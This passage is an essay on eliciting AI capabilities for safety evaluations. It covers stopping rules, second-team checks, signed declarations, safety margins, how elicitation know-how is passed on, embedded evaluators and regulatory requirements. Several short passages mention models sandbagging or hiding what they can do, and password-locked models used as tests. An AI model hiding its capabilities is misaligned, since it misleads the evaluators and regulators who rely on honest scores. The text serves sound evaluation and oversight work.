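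A budget is easy to check, but it measures only the resources the evaluators used. In a tiered system, poor elicitation in the first tier can also go undetected, because a low score looks reassuring and nobody starts the second tier, which would have exposed the problem. AISI has low confidence that its first tier reaches a model's most advanced capabilities, and it treats false negatives as an open question. Outside evaluators may not get to choose their budget. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they depend on developers' voluntary cooperation, and quotes an expert who blames this for short testing windows and limited access.

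A more informative rule is to stop when further effort no longer raises the score. In this invented example, Team A tries to improve a model's performance on 100 tuning tasks in hacking:

| Total hours of work | Team A's score | Gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | – |
| 20 | 38% | 7 points |
| 40 | 41% | 3 points |
| 80 | 42% | 1 point |

If each further doubling of effort adds a third as much as the one before, Team A can gain at most another half a point, however long it works. Team A stops at 42%. Team B then takes over the method and notices in the transcripts that the scaffold kills any command that runs for more than a minute. Scanning a large network takes longer than that, so the model has been working without its scans. Team B raises the limit, and 15 hours later the score is 61%.

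Team A's curve was a reasonable forecast of what the team would find with its own ideas, but it contained no information about the effect of changing the time limit, because nobody on the team had thought of doing that. The flattening was also less certain than it looked. If two methods' results on the same task correlate at 0.5, the difference between their scores on 100 tasks has a margin of about ±10 points, so the team could not have distinguished a useless change from one worth five points.

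METR's rule of stopping after the five most important causes of failure limits the work, but any new failures that appear are evidence that the search is incomplete. One fault can hide another, since an agent that cannot log in never reaches the later step where a second fault would stop it. The count also depends on how people sort the failures. One reader might group a dozen of them under "poor planning" and count one cause, while another splits the same dozen into four. An outside reviewer can confirm that the team addressed five causes but not that the sixth was unimportant.

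Recovering a planted capability, as in the experiments with password-locked models, is the closest equivalent to detecting an injected pulse. Collins's objection applies here too, because a planted skill may be easier to recover than a natural one. Gravitational-wave researchers later made their test harder by secretly adding fake signals to the data, so that analysts had to treat them as possibly real. A manager could similarly include a locked model among those a team is testing, to see whether the team searches hard enough when it does not know there is a hidden capability to find.

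The remaining option is to ask a second team to try for a higher score. METR's protocol includes this test in its definition of adequate elicitation, which depends on whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the score. Under that definition, a team has done enough once it has used up the obvious improvements, even if the model could do more with an unexpected method.

If a second team also fails to find a large improvement, that is reassuring to the extent that the two teams think differently. Suppose each team has a 40% chance of missing such an improvement. If their chances are independent, both will miss it 16% of the time. But suppose instead that in 20% of cases the improvement depends on an idea that nobody in the field has had, and that in the other cases each team independently has a 25% chance of missing it. Each team still misses it 40% of the time, but both miss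 it 25% of the time, and adding more teams can't reduce the chance that they all miss it below 20%. A second team with a different background is therefore worth more than a third team that uses the same scaffold and reads the same papers.

### Scores that later teams beat

Several published scores have turned out to be far too low. According to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, researchers at Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, cite two early hacking tests, CyberSecEval 2 and InterCode-CTF, on which later teams got much higher scores after adjusting the setup. Google's Project Naptime, for example, reached a 100% success rate on memory attacks. More recently, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing the harness.

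Palisade then tried opening elicitation to anyone who wanted to compete, which it describes in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025). In one contest, run with the hacking platform Hack The Box, human teams and AI agents attempted 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering. The best AI team, which won $750, reports in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) that its agent solved 19 of them and ranked sixth among all teams, human and AI, in the first three hours.

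A Claude Code agent set up by Palisade's own staff came second among the AI teams. *Cybersecurity AI* reports that the next AI team after the winner reached the same score half an hour later. The contest is good evidence that outsiders can reach a high score for very little prize money, but weak evidence that they get more out of a model than a competent in-house team does, because a score of 19 out of 20 left almost no room for anyone to do better. *Cybersecurity AI* interprets the cluster of equal scores as a sign that agents had reached a performance ceiling on challenges of this type, but a simpler explanation is that the challenges were too easy to distinguish between the agents.

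An open contest also requires a model that the public can already use. Before release, the developer would have to invite a few trusted teams instead, and would lose some of the variety that makes a crowd useful.

These cases show that a first score can be badly wrong, but not how often this happens. People are more likely to publish an improvement than a failed attempt at one, although METR did report that switching to developers' own coding agents brought no gain.

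### A statement that can be checked later

At the end of an evaluation, METR wants the researchers to sign a declaration that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they do not think another team is likely to improve significantly on their score. If they used a safety margin, they also state that they believe it is large enough.

Evaluators can sign a declaration that they know of no easy change they expect to improve the model's results. This replaces a claim that nobody can establish, that the model is incapable, with a claim about what the evaluators know and expect. Signing it also gives them a reason to try improvements that were suggested but never tried. But an evaluator who has barely looked for improvements can also sign honestly, so the declaration is more informative alongside a log of what she tried. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett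 and Thiergart (2024) want developers to also justify the assumption that elicitation was adequate, though they doubt that developers can currently justify many of the assumptions behind evaluations well.

METR proposes checking the declarations afterwards. Ideally, another team tries to improve the score significantly, and someone later compares the model's actual performance with the evaluators' projection. Over time, this would give each group of evaluators a track record. For example, if other teams made large improvements after 3 of a group's 20 declarations, the group's failure rate would be 15%, although with so few cases the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 38%.

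For the record to be fair, someone has to define "easy" and "dramatically" numerically before the second team begins, for example as a gain of 15 points within 40 hours. The second team should use only methods that were available when the first team signed its declaration. A technique invented two years later shows that the safety margin was too small, but not that the first team overlooked something easy. The checks also have to cover a random selection of declarations, because teams that choose which scores to challenge will probably pick the ones that look beatable, making the failure rate too high.

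### Enough for whom

It is easier to decide when to stop eliciting if the evaluation concerns a particular kind of user. To find out whether a person with no training can get a model's help with an intrusion within a week, evaluators can recruit such people and watch them try. There is no natural stopping point if the question is only whether the model can help with an intrusion. AISI also suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations with inexperienced users, so that the test does not benefit from an expert's wording. For a motivated attacker with money, AISI aims to use more specialised elicitation, but it acknowledges that it has "a long way to go" before it can claim to come close to what such a person could achieve.

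Even when the evaluator has specified the type of user, a test can rule out only fairly high success rates. If 30 recruits all fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of similar people would succeed. That may be acceptable if 20 people are likely to try, but not if 20,000 are, since nearly 2,000 of them could still succeed.

Somebody also has to decide what the user can get from others. An amateur who could never write a scaffold may be able to download one, and the relevant score is then close to the expert's. Recruits paid by the hour may give up sooner than someone with a grudge. If thieves or employees could take the model's weights, the relevant user may be a professional team that can retrain the model. A written protocol can state all these assumptions, but choosing them requires knowledge of real attackers.

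### Leaving room for later improvement

Evaluators can also accept that they have not found the model's best performance and allow for the shortfall. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) says that developers must either elicit performance close to the model's ceiling or know how to extrapolate to the ceiling from what they observed, for instance from past improvements in elicitation.

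METR's 2024 protocol shows how the calculation could work. It sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with each level covering tasks four times as long as the one below. The evaluator averages the model's success rates within each level and adds the averages to get *L*, which she converts into a score in hours:

*H* = 4^*L* / 60.

In one of METR's examples, a model's success rates on seven levels are 100%, 94%, 80%, 50%, 10%, 0% and 0%, which makes *L* 3.34 and *H* about 1.7 hours. Suppose better elicitation later added 20 percentage points at each of the levels where the model now scores 80%, 50% and 10%. *L* would rise by 0.6, which would multiply *H* by 4^0.6, or about 2.3, and bring it to about 3.9 hours. If a model with a score of 4 hours would need extra safeguards, the developer should have them ready when the measured score reaches about 1.7 hours, as it has here.

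Choosing the size of the improvement to assume takes judgement, although the arithmetic after that is simple. Suppose later work on ten earlier models had raised their scores by 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 25 and 37 points. The average is 10, but a margin of 10 points would have been too small for two models. A margin of 37 would have covered them all while imposing safeguards on many models that did not need them. The record is also uncertain, because a zero may mean only that nobody did further work on that model.

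The margin also depends on how long it has to last. AISI recommends testing again when outsiders release new agent frameworks or find new ways to elicit capabilities. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can retest it and tighten the safeguards if the score rises, so its margin has to cover only the months until the next test. Once the weights are public, nobody can withdraw them, so the margin has to cover every elicitation method that people will invent while the model is in use.

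## How elicitation judgement is passed on

People who are good at elicitation learned much of it from somebody else. The skill can spread quickly if people can learn it from documents, but if they need personal contact, it will spread only as fast as the few people who have it can teach. Nobody seems to have studied directly how elicitation skill is passed on, so much of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields, and the oldest of it comes from laser physics.

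### The laser builders

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Several British laboratories tried to build their own. Collins interviewed their staff for *The TEA Set* (1974) and found nobody who had succeeded using only published information. Every group with a working laser had been in contact with a group that already had one. Advice from a go-between who had never built one was not enough, and even direct contact sometimes failed.

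One missing detail was the length of an electrical lead, which had to be short. A circuit diagram does not show wire length. Some builders copied the layout of an existing laser and got the length right without knowing that it mattered, so they could not have told anyone else. Once somebody had worked out that it mattered, they could explain it in a sentence.

A later case is closer to elicitation because it involved a measurement. A crystal's quality factor describes how long it keeps vibrating after a push. A poor suspension damps the vibration, so bad technique makes a good crystal look poor, much as bad elicitation makes a capable model look weak. Physicists in Moscow reported very high quality factors for sapphire, and Western groups failed to match them for about 20 years. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins attributes the delay partly to missing know-how,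 such as the way to prepare the thread that holds the crystal. A group in Glasgow succeeded after working with a member of the Moscow team.

Both cases support the narrow claim that an expert can write an honest account of an elicitation method and still leave out something essential, because the expert doesn't know which details matter. GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 fit this pattern, since the people who traced them to the harness already knew how the model normally ran.

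The analogy is weak in one important respect, because an evaluator can now send a colleague a working setup far more easily than anyone could post a working laser in 1970. The evaluator sends a container, a package that holds the scaffold, prompts, settings and exact software versions, and the colleague can run it the same afternoon without understanding any of it. If the laser builders had been able to do this, the short lead would have arrived with the rest of the laser.

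A recipient can use a container to repeat a score if the model has not changed, but she does not learn from it how to find a better method for the next model. The laser study is most relevant to that second ability, and even there its evidence is only suggestive, because Collins studied few laboratories and those with good contacts may also have had better equipment or more determined staff.

### What files can carry

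Shared code preserves a method exactly but usually omits the reasons for it. An evaluator who inherits a scaffold that summarises old messages at 130,000 tokens can't tell whether its author tested ten values or used the first one that worked. A cautious evaluator will leave the number alone, and her successor may keep it even after the model it suited has been retired. A log that gives the reason for each change would help, but few people write down choices they made without thinking.

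Negative results fill some of these gaps. The AI Security Institute, whose staff already share their negative results, wants common tools and places to exchange results across the safety, security and wider capabilities communities. But one team's failure is often weak evidence. A test on 72 items can have a margin of ±12 points on the difference between two prompts, so a team may report no benefit from a change that improves the score by five points. If four teams each test the change on 72 different items and pool their results, the margin falls to about ±6. Reports of failures are therefore much more useful when they include the raw scores, so that others can pool them, and enough of the method for a reader to see whether an unrelated fault, such as a broken tool, kept the change from working.

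Some of the most instructive failures are unsuitable for publication. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for maximum transparency about methods but would withhold sensitive details, such as datasets on hacking or biological weapons and insights into bypassing safeguards. An evaluator learning to elicit hacking skills needs this material and may have to join an institute to see it.

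Newcomers can learn to classify failures from annotated transcripts, which show an expert's decision next to the evidence for it. Written definitions seem to work less well, since three readers could label the failed run in three ways. But an expert annotates only what seems worth a comment. She may skim 200 messages and stop at one, without explaining why she skimmed the rest. The transcript also leaves out anything the scaffold did not record.

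A newer format is the skill file, a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent opens when the description matches its task. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested agents on more than 80 tasks with and without such files. Files prepared by people raised the average success rate by about 16 percentage points, though they lowered it on some tasks. Files that the models wrote for themselves gave no benefit on average. The models could follow know-how that they couldn't reliably produce, which is a reason for experienced evaluators to write theirs down for agents as well as for colleagues. Evaluators also need to distinguish between giving a skill file to an agent that reads transcripts for them and giving one to the model under test. In the second case, the file becomes part of the elicitation method and may supply the skill that the test is meant to measure.

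### Working groups, courses and apprenticeship

The AI Security Institute has set up a working group on elicitation for what it calls its growing community of practice. The term comes from *Situated Learning* (1991), in which Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger describe how tailors, midwives and other workers learn by taking part in a group's work, starting with small, peripheral tasks. Members of a working group tell each other things that nobody would put in a report, such as a suspicion that a certain tool fails on long inputs. They also pass on mistakes, and people outside the group don't hear any of this.

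Courses reach more people. In the evaluations part of ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, students build an agent that gets from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. They improve it with better prompts, a reasoning step and extra tools, and see a weak agent become capable without any change to the model. But the exercise has a known solution, so it cannot teach them when to doubt a low score that nobody has yet beaten.

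An apprentice sees real cases only if the work is arranged so that she can. *Situated Learning* describes trainee butchers whose supermarkets put them to work at the wrapping machine, where they became good at wrapping but couldn't see the people cutting meat. A junior evaluator who spends a year restarting crashed runs could likewise miss the work she needs to learn if her seniors read the transcripts and decide what to fix in a meeting she doesn't attend.

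Researchers could run a trial to measure what apprenticeship adds. One group of trainees would get the best available documents, and another would get the same documents plus two weeks beside an experienced evaluator. Both groups would then look for faults planted in a scaffold. Suppose trainees find 40% of the faults with the documents alone, and the two weeks raise this to 60%. If each trainee looks for ten faults and results from the same trainee correlate at 0.2, the trial would need about 27 trainees in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a lot of trainees for such a small profession, but several institutes could run the trial together.

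### Evaluators inside the developers

Much of the relevant know-how belongs to developers' staff, who watch a model through months of training. Until recently, outside evaluators had little chance to learn from them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. The company says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

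Six METR employees have desks and company hardware at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

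People may learn more about elicitation from conversations than from documents. An engineer who has never thought to mention that a model needs its tools described in a certain way will probably mention it when someone at the next desk complains that the tools don't work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to watch models develop during training and to speak directly to employees.

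The same agreement limits how widely the knowledge can be shared. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work. Anthropic keeps its architecture from the team partly because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Both restrictions are reasonable protection against leaks, but they mean that six people may learn a great deal and be unable to teach it. METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices, and Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions. But a report on those subjects would not necessarily include a working knowledge of how to get the best out of a Claude model.

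OpenAI's version began a month later. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, they get model checkpoints, source code and discussions with the researchers responsible. In its planned first assessment, METR will choose its own priorities and run its own elicitation experiments on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. It may publish information based on discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to attest. The evaluators are therefore least free to publish what they learn through conversation, the channel best suited to passing on unwritten knowledge. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but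 objects that they get less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

None of these organisations presents embedding as a way to train evaluators, and it is too early to know whether the teams' elicitation has improved. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to embed several organisations and let them share how their conclusions differ from each other's and from company staff's. This would make the learning easier to see, and other evaluators could learn a lot from a published disagreement over why a model failed, with both sides' reasons.

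### Whether a protocol travels between institutes

If a written protocol contained everything that mattered, two institutes could follow it separately and get the same result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, ran three joint testing exercises that are relevant to this.

The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led the first, a pilot in November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download, on academic knowledge, on whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text, and on its command of several languages. The participants reported that small differences in method could affect the results, and so could model optimisation techniques, which probably include quantisation. Sharing a model file therefore did not guarantee that everyone was testing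 the same thing.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes the second exercise, which Singapore led in February 2025. The institutes gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, covering five kinds of harm. People and a language model both graded the answers. The strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of the automatic grader varied between languages and types of harm. The participants asked for translations that take account of culture, more rigorous testing of the automatic grader's instructions and clearer guidelines for the human graders. Each request concerns something that the shared procedure had left people to decide for themselves. However, to the extent that institutes handled their own languages, the design cannot separate differences between languages from differences between institutes.

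The third exercise, in 2025, moved on to agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and the leaking of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led tests on hacking. The participants focused more on problems of method than on the models' scores, which was reasonable for such a new kind of test. But none of the three exercises measured the main quantity, which is how much scores vary when several institutes follow the same elicitation protocol on the same model.

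Chemistry laboratories measure this routinely. Suppose six institutes each run the protocol five times. Repeated runs at one institute have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the six averages have a standard deviation of 5 points. Chance between runs contributes 2²/5, or 0.8, to the variance of the averages, which leaves 24.2 for real differences between institutes. Two runs at the same institute will then usually differ by less than

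1.96 × √(2 × 4) ≈ 5.5 points,

but two runs at different institutes may differ by up to

1.96 × √(2 × (24.2 + 4)) ≈ 15 points.

The institutes could next exchange containers and run each other's code. If the spread in their results nearly disappears, the written protocol had left out something that the code contains. A spread that remains probably comes from how each institute serves the model or grades the answers. AISI expects the Network's shared guidance to make evaluations more comparable, and this experiment would show by how much.

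### Learning to prompt

Researchers have studied ordinary users more closely than professional evaluators. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched ten people with no training in AI try to improve a chatbot that guided users through a recipe. The participants made changes ad hoc and rarely tested them systematically. They often decided whether a prompt worked after a single success or failure. They also carried over habits from teaching people, and many were reluctant to give the model examples. Current models need less careful prompting, but judging a change by one conversation is still just as misleading.

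In a randomised study from the same year, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested whether brief training helps. They assigned 758 management consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. On a product development task that suited the model, GPT-4 raised the quality of the work by 38%, and by 42.5% with the introduction. A second task was designed so that GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. On that task, 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the introduction. With roughly 125 people in each group, the 10-point difference between the two GPT-4 groups has a margin of error of about ±12 points, so the training may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it taught the consultants when to distrust the model.

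In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had prepared, scored about 16 points above the doctors who worked without it. The doctors who used GPT-4 may have scored lower than it did alone partly because some saw the right diagnosis and rejected it. But anyone could paste in the researchers' prompt, so sharing it would be an easier way to spread their skill than teaching every doctor to write prompts.

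People also adapt their prompts when the model improves. In *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts* (2024), Jahani and colleagues had about 1,900 participants try ten times to reproduce a picture with an image generator, without telling them which version they had. Those with the newer version, DALL-E 3, came closer to the target than those with DALL-E 2, and wrote longer and more descriptive prompts. The researchers then ran prompts written for one version through the other, and found that about half of the improvement came from the better model and half from the change in prompts. An evaluator who reuses old prompts on a new model may therefore underestimate how much it has improved.

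These studies are good evidence about the users an evaluator may want to imitate, such as an amateur seeking help with an intrusion, but much weaker evidence about evaluators themselves. A professional evaluator has logs, transcripts and scored items, so she is less likely to draw conclusions from one conversation. She may also spend weeks building a scaffold, which no participant had to do. The consultants wanted a good answer to one question, while she is trying to find the most the model can do across many, and has to judge whether she has found it.

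### Putting judgement into words

Product teams also have difficulty describing what they do. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), 19 people who build products on language models described how they evaluate them. Twelve began with what they called vibe checks, informal trials of the system that they judged by feel. Only three could explain with any clarity what they did in these checks.

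Eleven participants were trying to make such methods reusable, though most had not got as far as they wanted. One listed the qualities he noticed when he liked or disliked an output, and gave the list to a language model as criteria. The model picked out specific strengths and weaknesses, and he made the final decision. Another participant started from outcomes the product must avoid, derived requirements from them and tied every test to a requirement, so that a failed test pointed to what had gone wrong. Only six described documenting and sharing their practices, for example as prompt libraries or sets of verified answers.

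Van der Maden and colleagues conclude that informal checks are a necessary adaptation to unpredictable models and deserve support. The interviews show that capable people rely on these checks, but they are weaker evidence that the judgement behind the checks must stay informal. This is because people who cannot describe a skill in the abstract can often explain what they are doing when they have a specific case to work on.

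That is the premise of Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. Their method has four main steps:

1. Show several senior experts the same AI outputs, and ask what they noticed, what they compared it with and what would have changed their minds.
2. Look for reasoning that recurs across experts, and write it up as a draft standard with a rating scale.
3. Have other experts apply the standard independently, and revise it where they persistently disagree.
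4. Fix the standard, then adjust an automatic judge until it reproduces the experts' labels.

They tried it on AI answers about the news. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Two experts using the standards on new answers reached 0.83 and 0.69 on source quality and 0.72 on political neutrality, where they disagreed a little over a quarter as often as expected by chance. The automatic judge also matched the experts better on source quality than language models without the standards did. The paper comes from Forum AI, a company that builds such judges and keeps its test sets private, so independent replication would be valuable.

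The method could be applied to elicitation. An interviewer could show three experienced evaluators the same failed run, ask each when they first suspected that the scaffold was at fault, and turn the clues they have in common into a checklist. Newcomers with the checklist should then agree with experts on new transcripts more often than newcomers without it.

Such a checklist would probably work better for some judgements than for others. Goldfarb and colleagues cite Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that expert intuition is reliable when a field has regular patterns and gives people the feedback they need to learn them. An evaluator who suspects that a log is truncated can fix it and see within the hour whether the score rises. If she stops too early, she learns of the mistake only if another team later beats her score, which may take months or never happen. Her sense of what to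 fix therefore deserves more trust than her sense of when to stop, though interviews would record both accurately.

Interviews can also recover knowledge that published studies leave out. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) sought tacit knowledge by interviewing 16 experts on human uplift studies, which measure how much access to AI improves people's performance. Three of the 16 studies they discussed were unlikely ever to be published, for reasons of security or commercial secrecy. The interviews yielded nine recurring problems and a set of remedies for each. But only 16 of the 53 people invited took part, and only one of them worked for an AI company. That would be a serious gap in interviews about elicitation, since developers' staff probably know the most about it.

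### How know-how goes out of date

Skills disappear when people stop practising them. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that even nuclear weapons could be uninvented if a generation of designers retired without successors. Elicitation know-how can also become outdated while everyone who has it is still working, because the models change.

Suppose a team keeps a file of elicitation tips, and each new generation of models makes 30% of the remaining useful tips useless. After two generations about half still work, and after three about a third. If the tips are undated, a newcomer can't tell which ones still work. If the team labelled each tip with the model and the test that supported it, they could retest the important ones at every release.

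Some knowledge about elicitation goes out of date faster than the rest. The advice to ask for step-by-step reasoning lost most of its value within a few years, once models reasoned without being asked. The rule about which models need their earlier reasoning returned to them applies only while those models are in use. The habit of checking whether a limit has cut something off has stayed useful, first with token limits on short answers and later with time limits on an agent's commands. Courses and apprenticeships would do well to teach habits like this and leave facts about particular models to files that people can update.

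Paskov and colleagues list users' varied and changing proficiency among the main threats to uplift studies, along with models that change during a study. Two of the remedies are to bring all participants to a similar level of AI literacy and to keep fixed versions of the model. An elicitation team could also keep an older model and run its current method on it, to tell how much of a rise in scores came from the new model and how much from the team's growing skill.

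More capable models may make some of this skill unnecessary. Reasoning models have already eliminated much of the work of wording prompts, and automatic optimisers may take over the rest. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own tools for some ARC-AGI-3 games, work that an evaluator might once have done.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Even Astra did far worse on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness without its usual memory features. Automation can also hinder the person using it. In the image experiment, DALL-E 3 lost 58% of its advantage over DALL-E 2 when it rewrote participants' prompts without telling them, apparently because the rewriting moved the prompts away from what participants were trying to make. As models get better at finding loopholes or hiding what they can do, deciding whether a score is genuine also takes more judgement.

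An institute could track how much elicitation skill matters by giving a newcomer and an experienced evaluator the same model, budget and tasks at each major release, and recording the difference between their scores. If the difference shrank from, say, 16 points to 6 over several releases, on tasks hard enough that neither person scored near 100%, the skill would be losing its value. One pair of people would prove little, since the newcomer might be unusually talented, but a trial with enough people to measure the effect of apprenticeship could also provide this comparison.

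## What standards and regulators can require and check

Regulators can't watch every evaluator work, so they have to put their requirements in writing and use records or tests to check whether teams complied. How much they can check depends largely on the kind of requirement.

### Procedures, results, disclosures and teams

A rule about elicitation can demand any of four things:

| Demand | Example | How an outsider can check |
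|---|---|---|
| A procedure | Tune the method on one set of items and report the score on another | Compare the logs with a record of the evaluation set made before tuning began |
| A result | A second team with 40 hours cannot raise the score by more than 10 points | Hire a second team and let it try |
| A disclosure | Publish the scaffold, the token budget and the number of methods tried | See whether every entry is there, then rerun a sample of the tests |
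| A qualified team | Staff the evaluation with both AI engineers and experts on the risk | Examine qualifications and conflicts of interest, and give the team a problem with a known answer |

An evaluator can show that she kept her tuning and evaluation sets separate without publishing either, though even complete records can't show that she tuned well. Before tuning, she deposits a cryptographic hash of the evaluation set, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters an item. Afterwards, an auditor recomputes the code and searches her logs for earlier runs on those items. She could have made such runs on a second account, so the auditor should also ask the model's provider to search its records for the text of the items.

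Checking a result takes more work, and chance can make the check misleading. Suppose a second team checks the first team's result with an equally good method, both teams succeed about half the time, and their results on the same task correlate at 0.5. On 100 tasks, the second team will appear more than 10 points better only about one time in 50. On 24 tasks, this will happen about one time in six, and the regulator will wrongly blame the first team.

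The more familiar kind of result rule sets a required score for the product itself, as crash-test rules do for cars. A carmaker wants a good result, so it has an incentive to prepare the car properly. A limit on a dangerous capability reverses that incentive, because a developer whose model must score below 20% on a hacking test can comply by doing a poor job of eliciting the model's capabilities.

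Keeping test questions secret doesn't remove that incentive. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses, which the company Scale AI built with a centre at NIST. The questions are held out so that developers can't train on them, and the best of roughly 30 models was about 67% accurate. If a regulator set a ceiling of 70% and let developers run the test, a developer could still choose a poor prompt to stay under it, even though its model couldn't have memorised the answers.

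An outsider therefore has to control the elicitation as well as the questions. NIST's programme for blind testing comes close to this, since NIST supplies the data, the metrics and the scoring. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that the programme begins by testing vision-language models on quantum science, genomics and public safety. A regulator could use the same arrangement to test for dangerous capabilities, which none of these tests covers.

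### What force the guidance has

Three documents matter most for elicitation, and only one of them is tied to a legal duty.

| Document | Stage | Force |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Initial public draft, January 2026 | Voluntary |
| The International Network's guidance on automated evaluation | Published July 2026 | Voluntary advice to third-party evaluators |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Final text, July 2025 | Voluntary to sign, but a recognised way to meet binding duties under the EU AI Act |

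NIST took comments on its draft until 31 March 2026, and the Network's guidance still linked to the draft version in July. The centre that wrote the draft has no power to compel anyone. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the centre's task, set by the US Secretary of Commerce in June 2025, as developing guidelines and helping industry develop voluntary standards. The government has since changed the centre's name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

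The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science addresses its guidance to third-party evaluators and tells them what they "should" do. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* likewise presents it as help for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. The law does not require evaluators to follow the guidance, but it could have indirect legal effect if a government department wrote it into a contract or a court used it to decide what a careful evaluator would have done.

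The EU Code is different because it is backed by a law, the AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing systemic risk, to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Providers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. Signing is optional, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must still satisfy the Act some other way. The European Commission can enforce the Act's rules for these models from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

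The Act required standardised protocols that did not exist when it became law. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) noted that there were then no standards to promote the quality or legitimacy of evaluations of general-purpose models. The Code fills part of this gap, mainly in Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter.

### What Appendix 3 asks for

The appendix requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the score reflects what the test was meant to measure rather than, say, a broken tool. External validity means that the result holds outside the test. An evaluation is reproducible if somebody else can repeat it and get the same result. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* has the same three goals and groups its advice by stage: design, implementation, execution and documentation.

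The Code also requires signatories' elicitation to be at least state of the art, with techniques that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, such as sandbagging. The elicitation must draw out at least as much capability as the relevant misusers could, and it must match the setting in which signatories expect people to use the model, for example by giving the model equivalent tools.

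The Code requires teams that combine technical knowledge of AI with knowledge of the risk in question. It suggests qualifications such as a relevant doctorate or comparable experience. Developers must also give these teams enough time, computing power, engineering support and access to the model.

An auditor can easily check several of these demands, at least partly. She can look up how many tokens the team spent and whether it had permission to fine-tune the model. If the evaluators left out a memory feature that the company's customers can use, the auditor can object that the test did not match the expected use. Raising that objection would have exposed the fault that limited the performance of GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

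A "state of the art" requirement is harder to apply. The scaffold that elicits the most capability from one model may be mediocre for the next, and a technique may be known only inside one company. A provider accused of falling short could reply that no published method would have done better. Qualifications are also an incomplete check, since a doctorate in microbiology is good evidence that someone can judge a laboratory protocol but weak evidence that they would notice a scaffold cutting off the instructions.

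Under the Act, the Commission can check a provider's claims by demanding documents and, if those are insufficient, by evaluating the model itself or appointing independent experts to do so. According to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), it has also appointed a scientific panel of outside experts, whose tasks include grading models' capabilities and setting methods of risk assessment. A developer has more reason to elicit its model's capabilities well if it expects a second team to test the model than if it expects only a request for documents.

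### Asking experts what to require

Regulators and standards bodies can poll practitioners to decide which practices belong in a rule. Evals-Consensus, a project to build agreement on evaluation practices, used the Delphi method, in which experts rate a list of proposals separately, see how the others answered, and rate them again. Organisers of Delphi studies usually set a threshold beforehand, often between 70% and 80% support, and count a proposal as agreed if it reaches that level.

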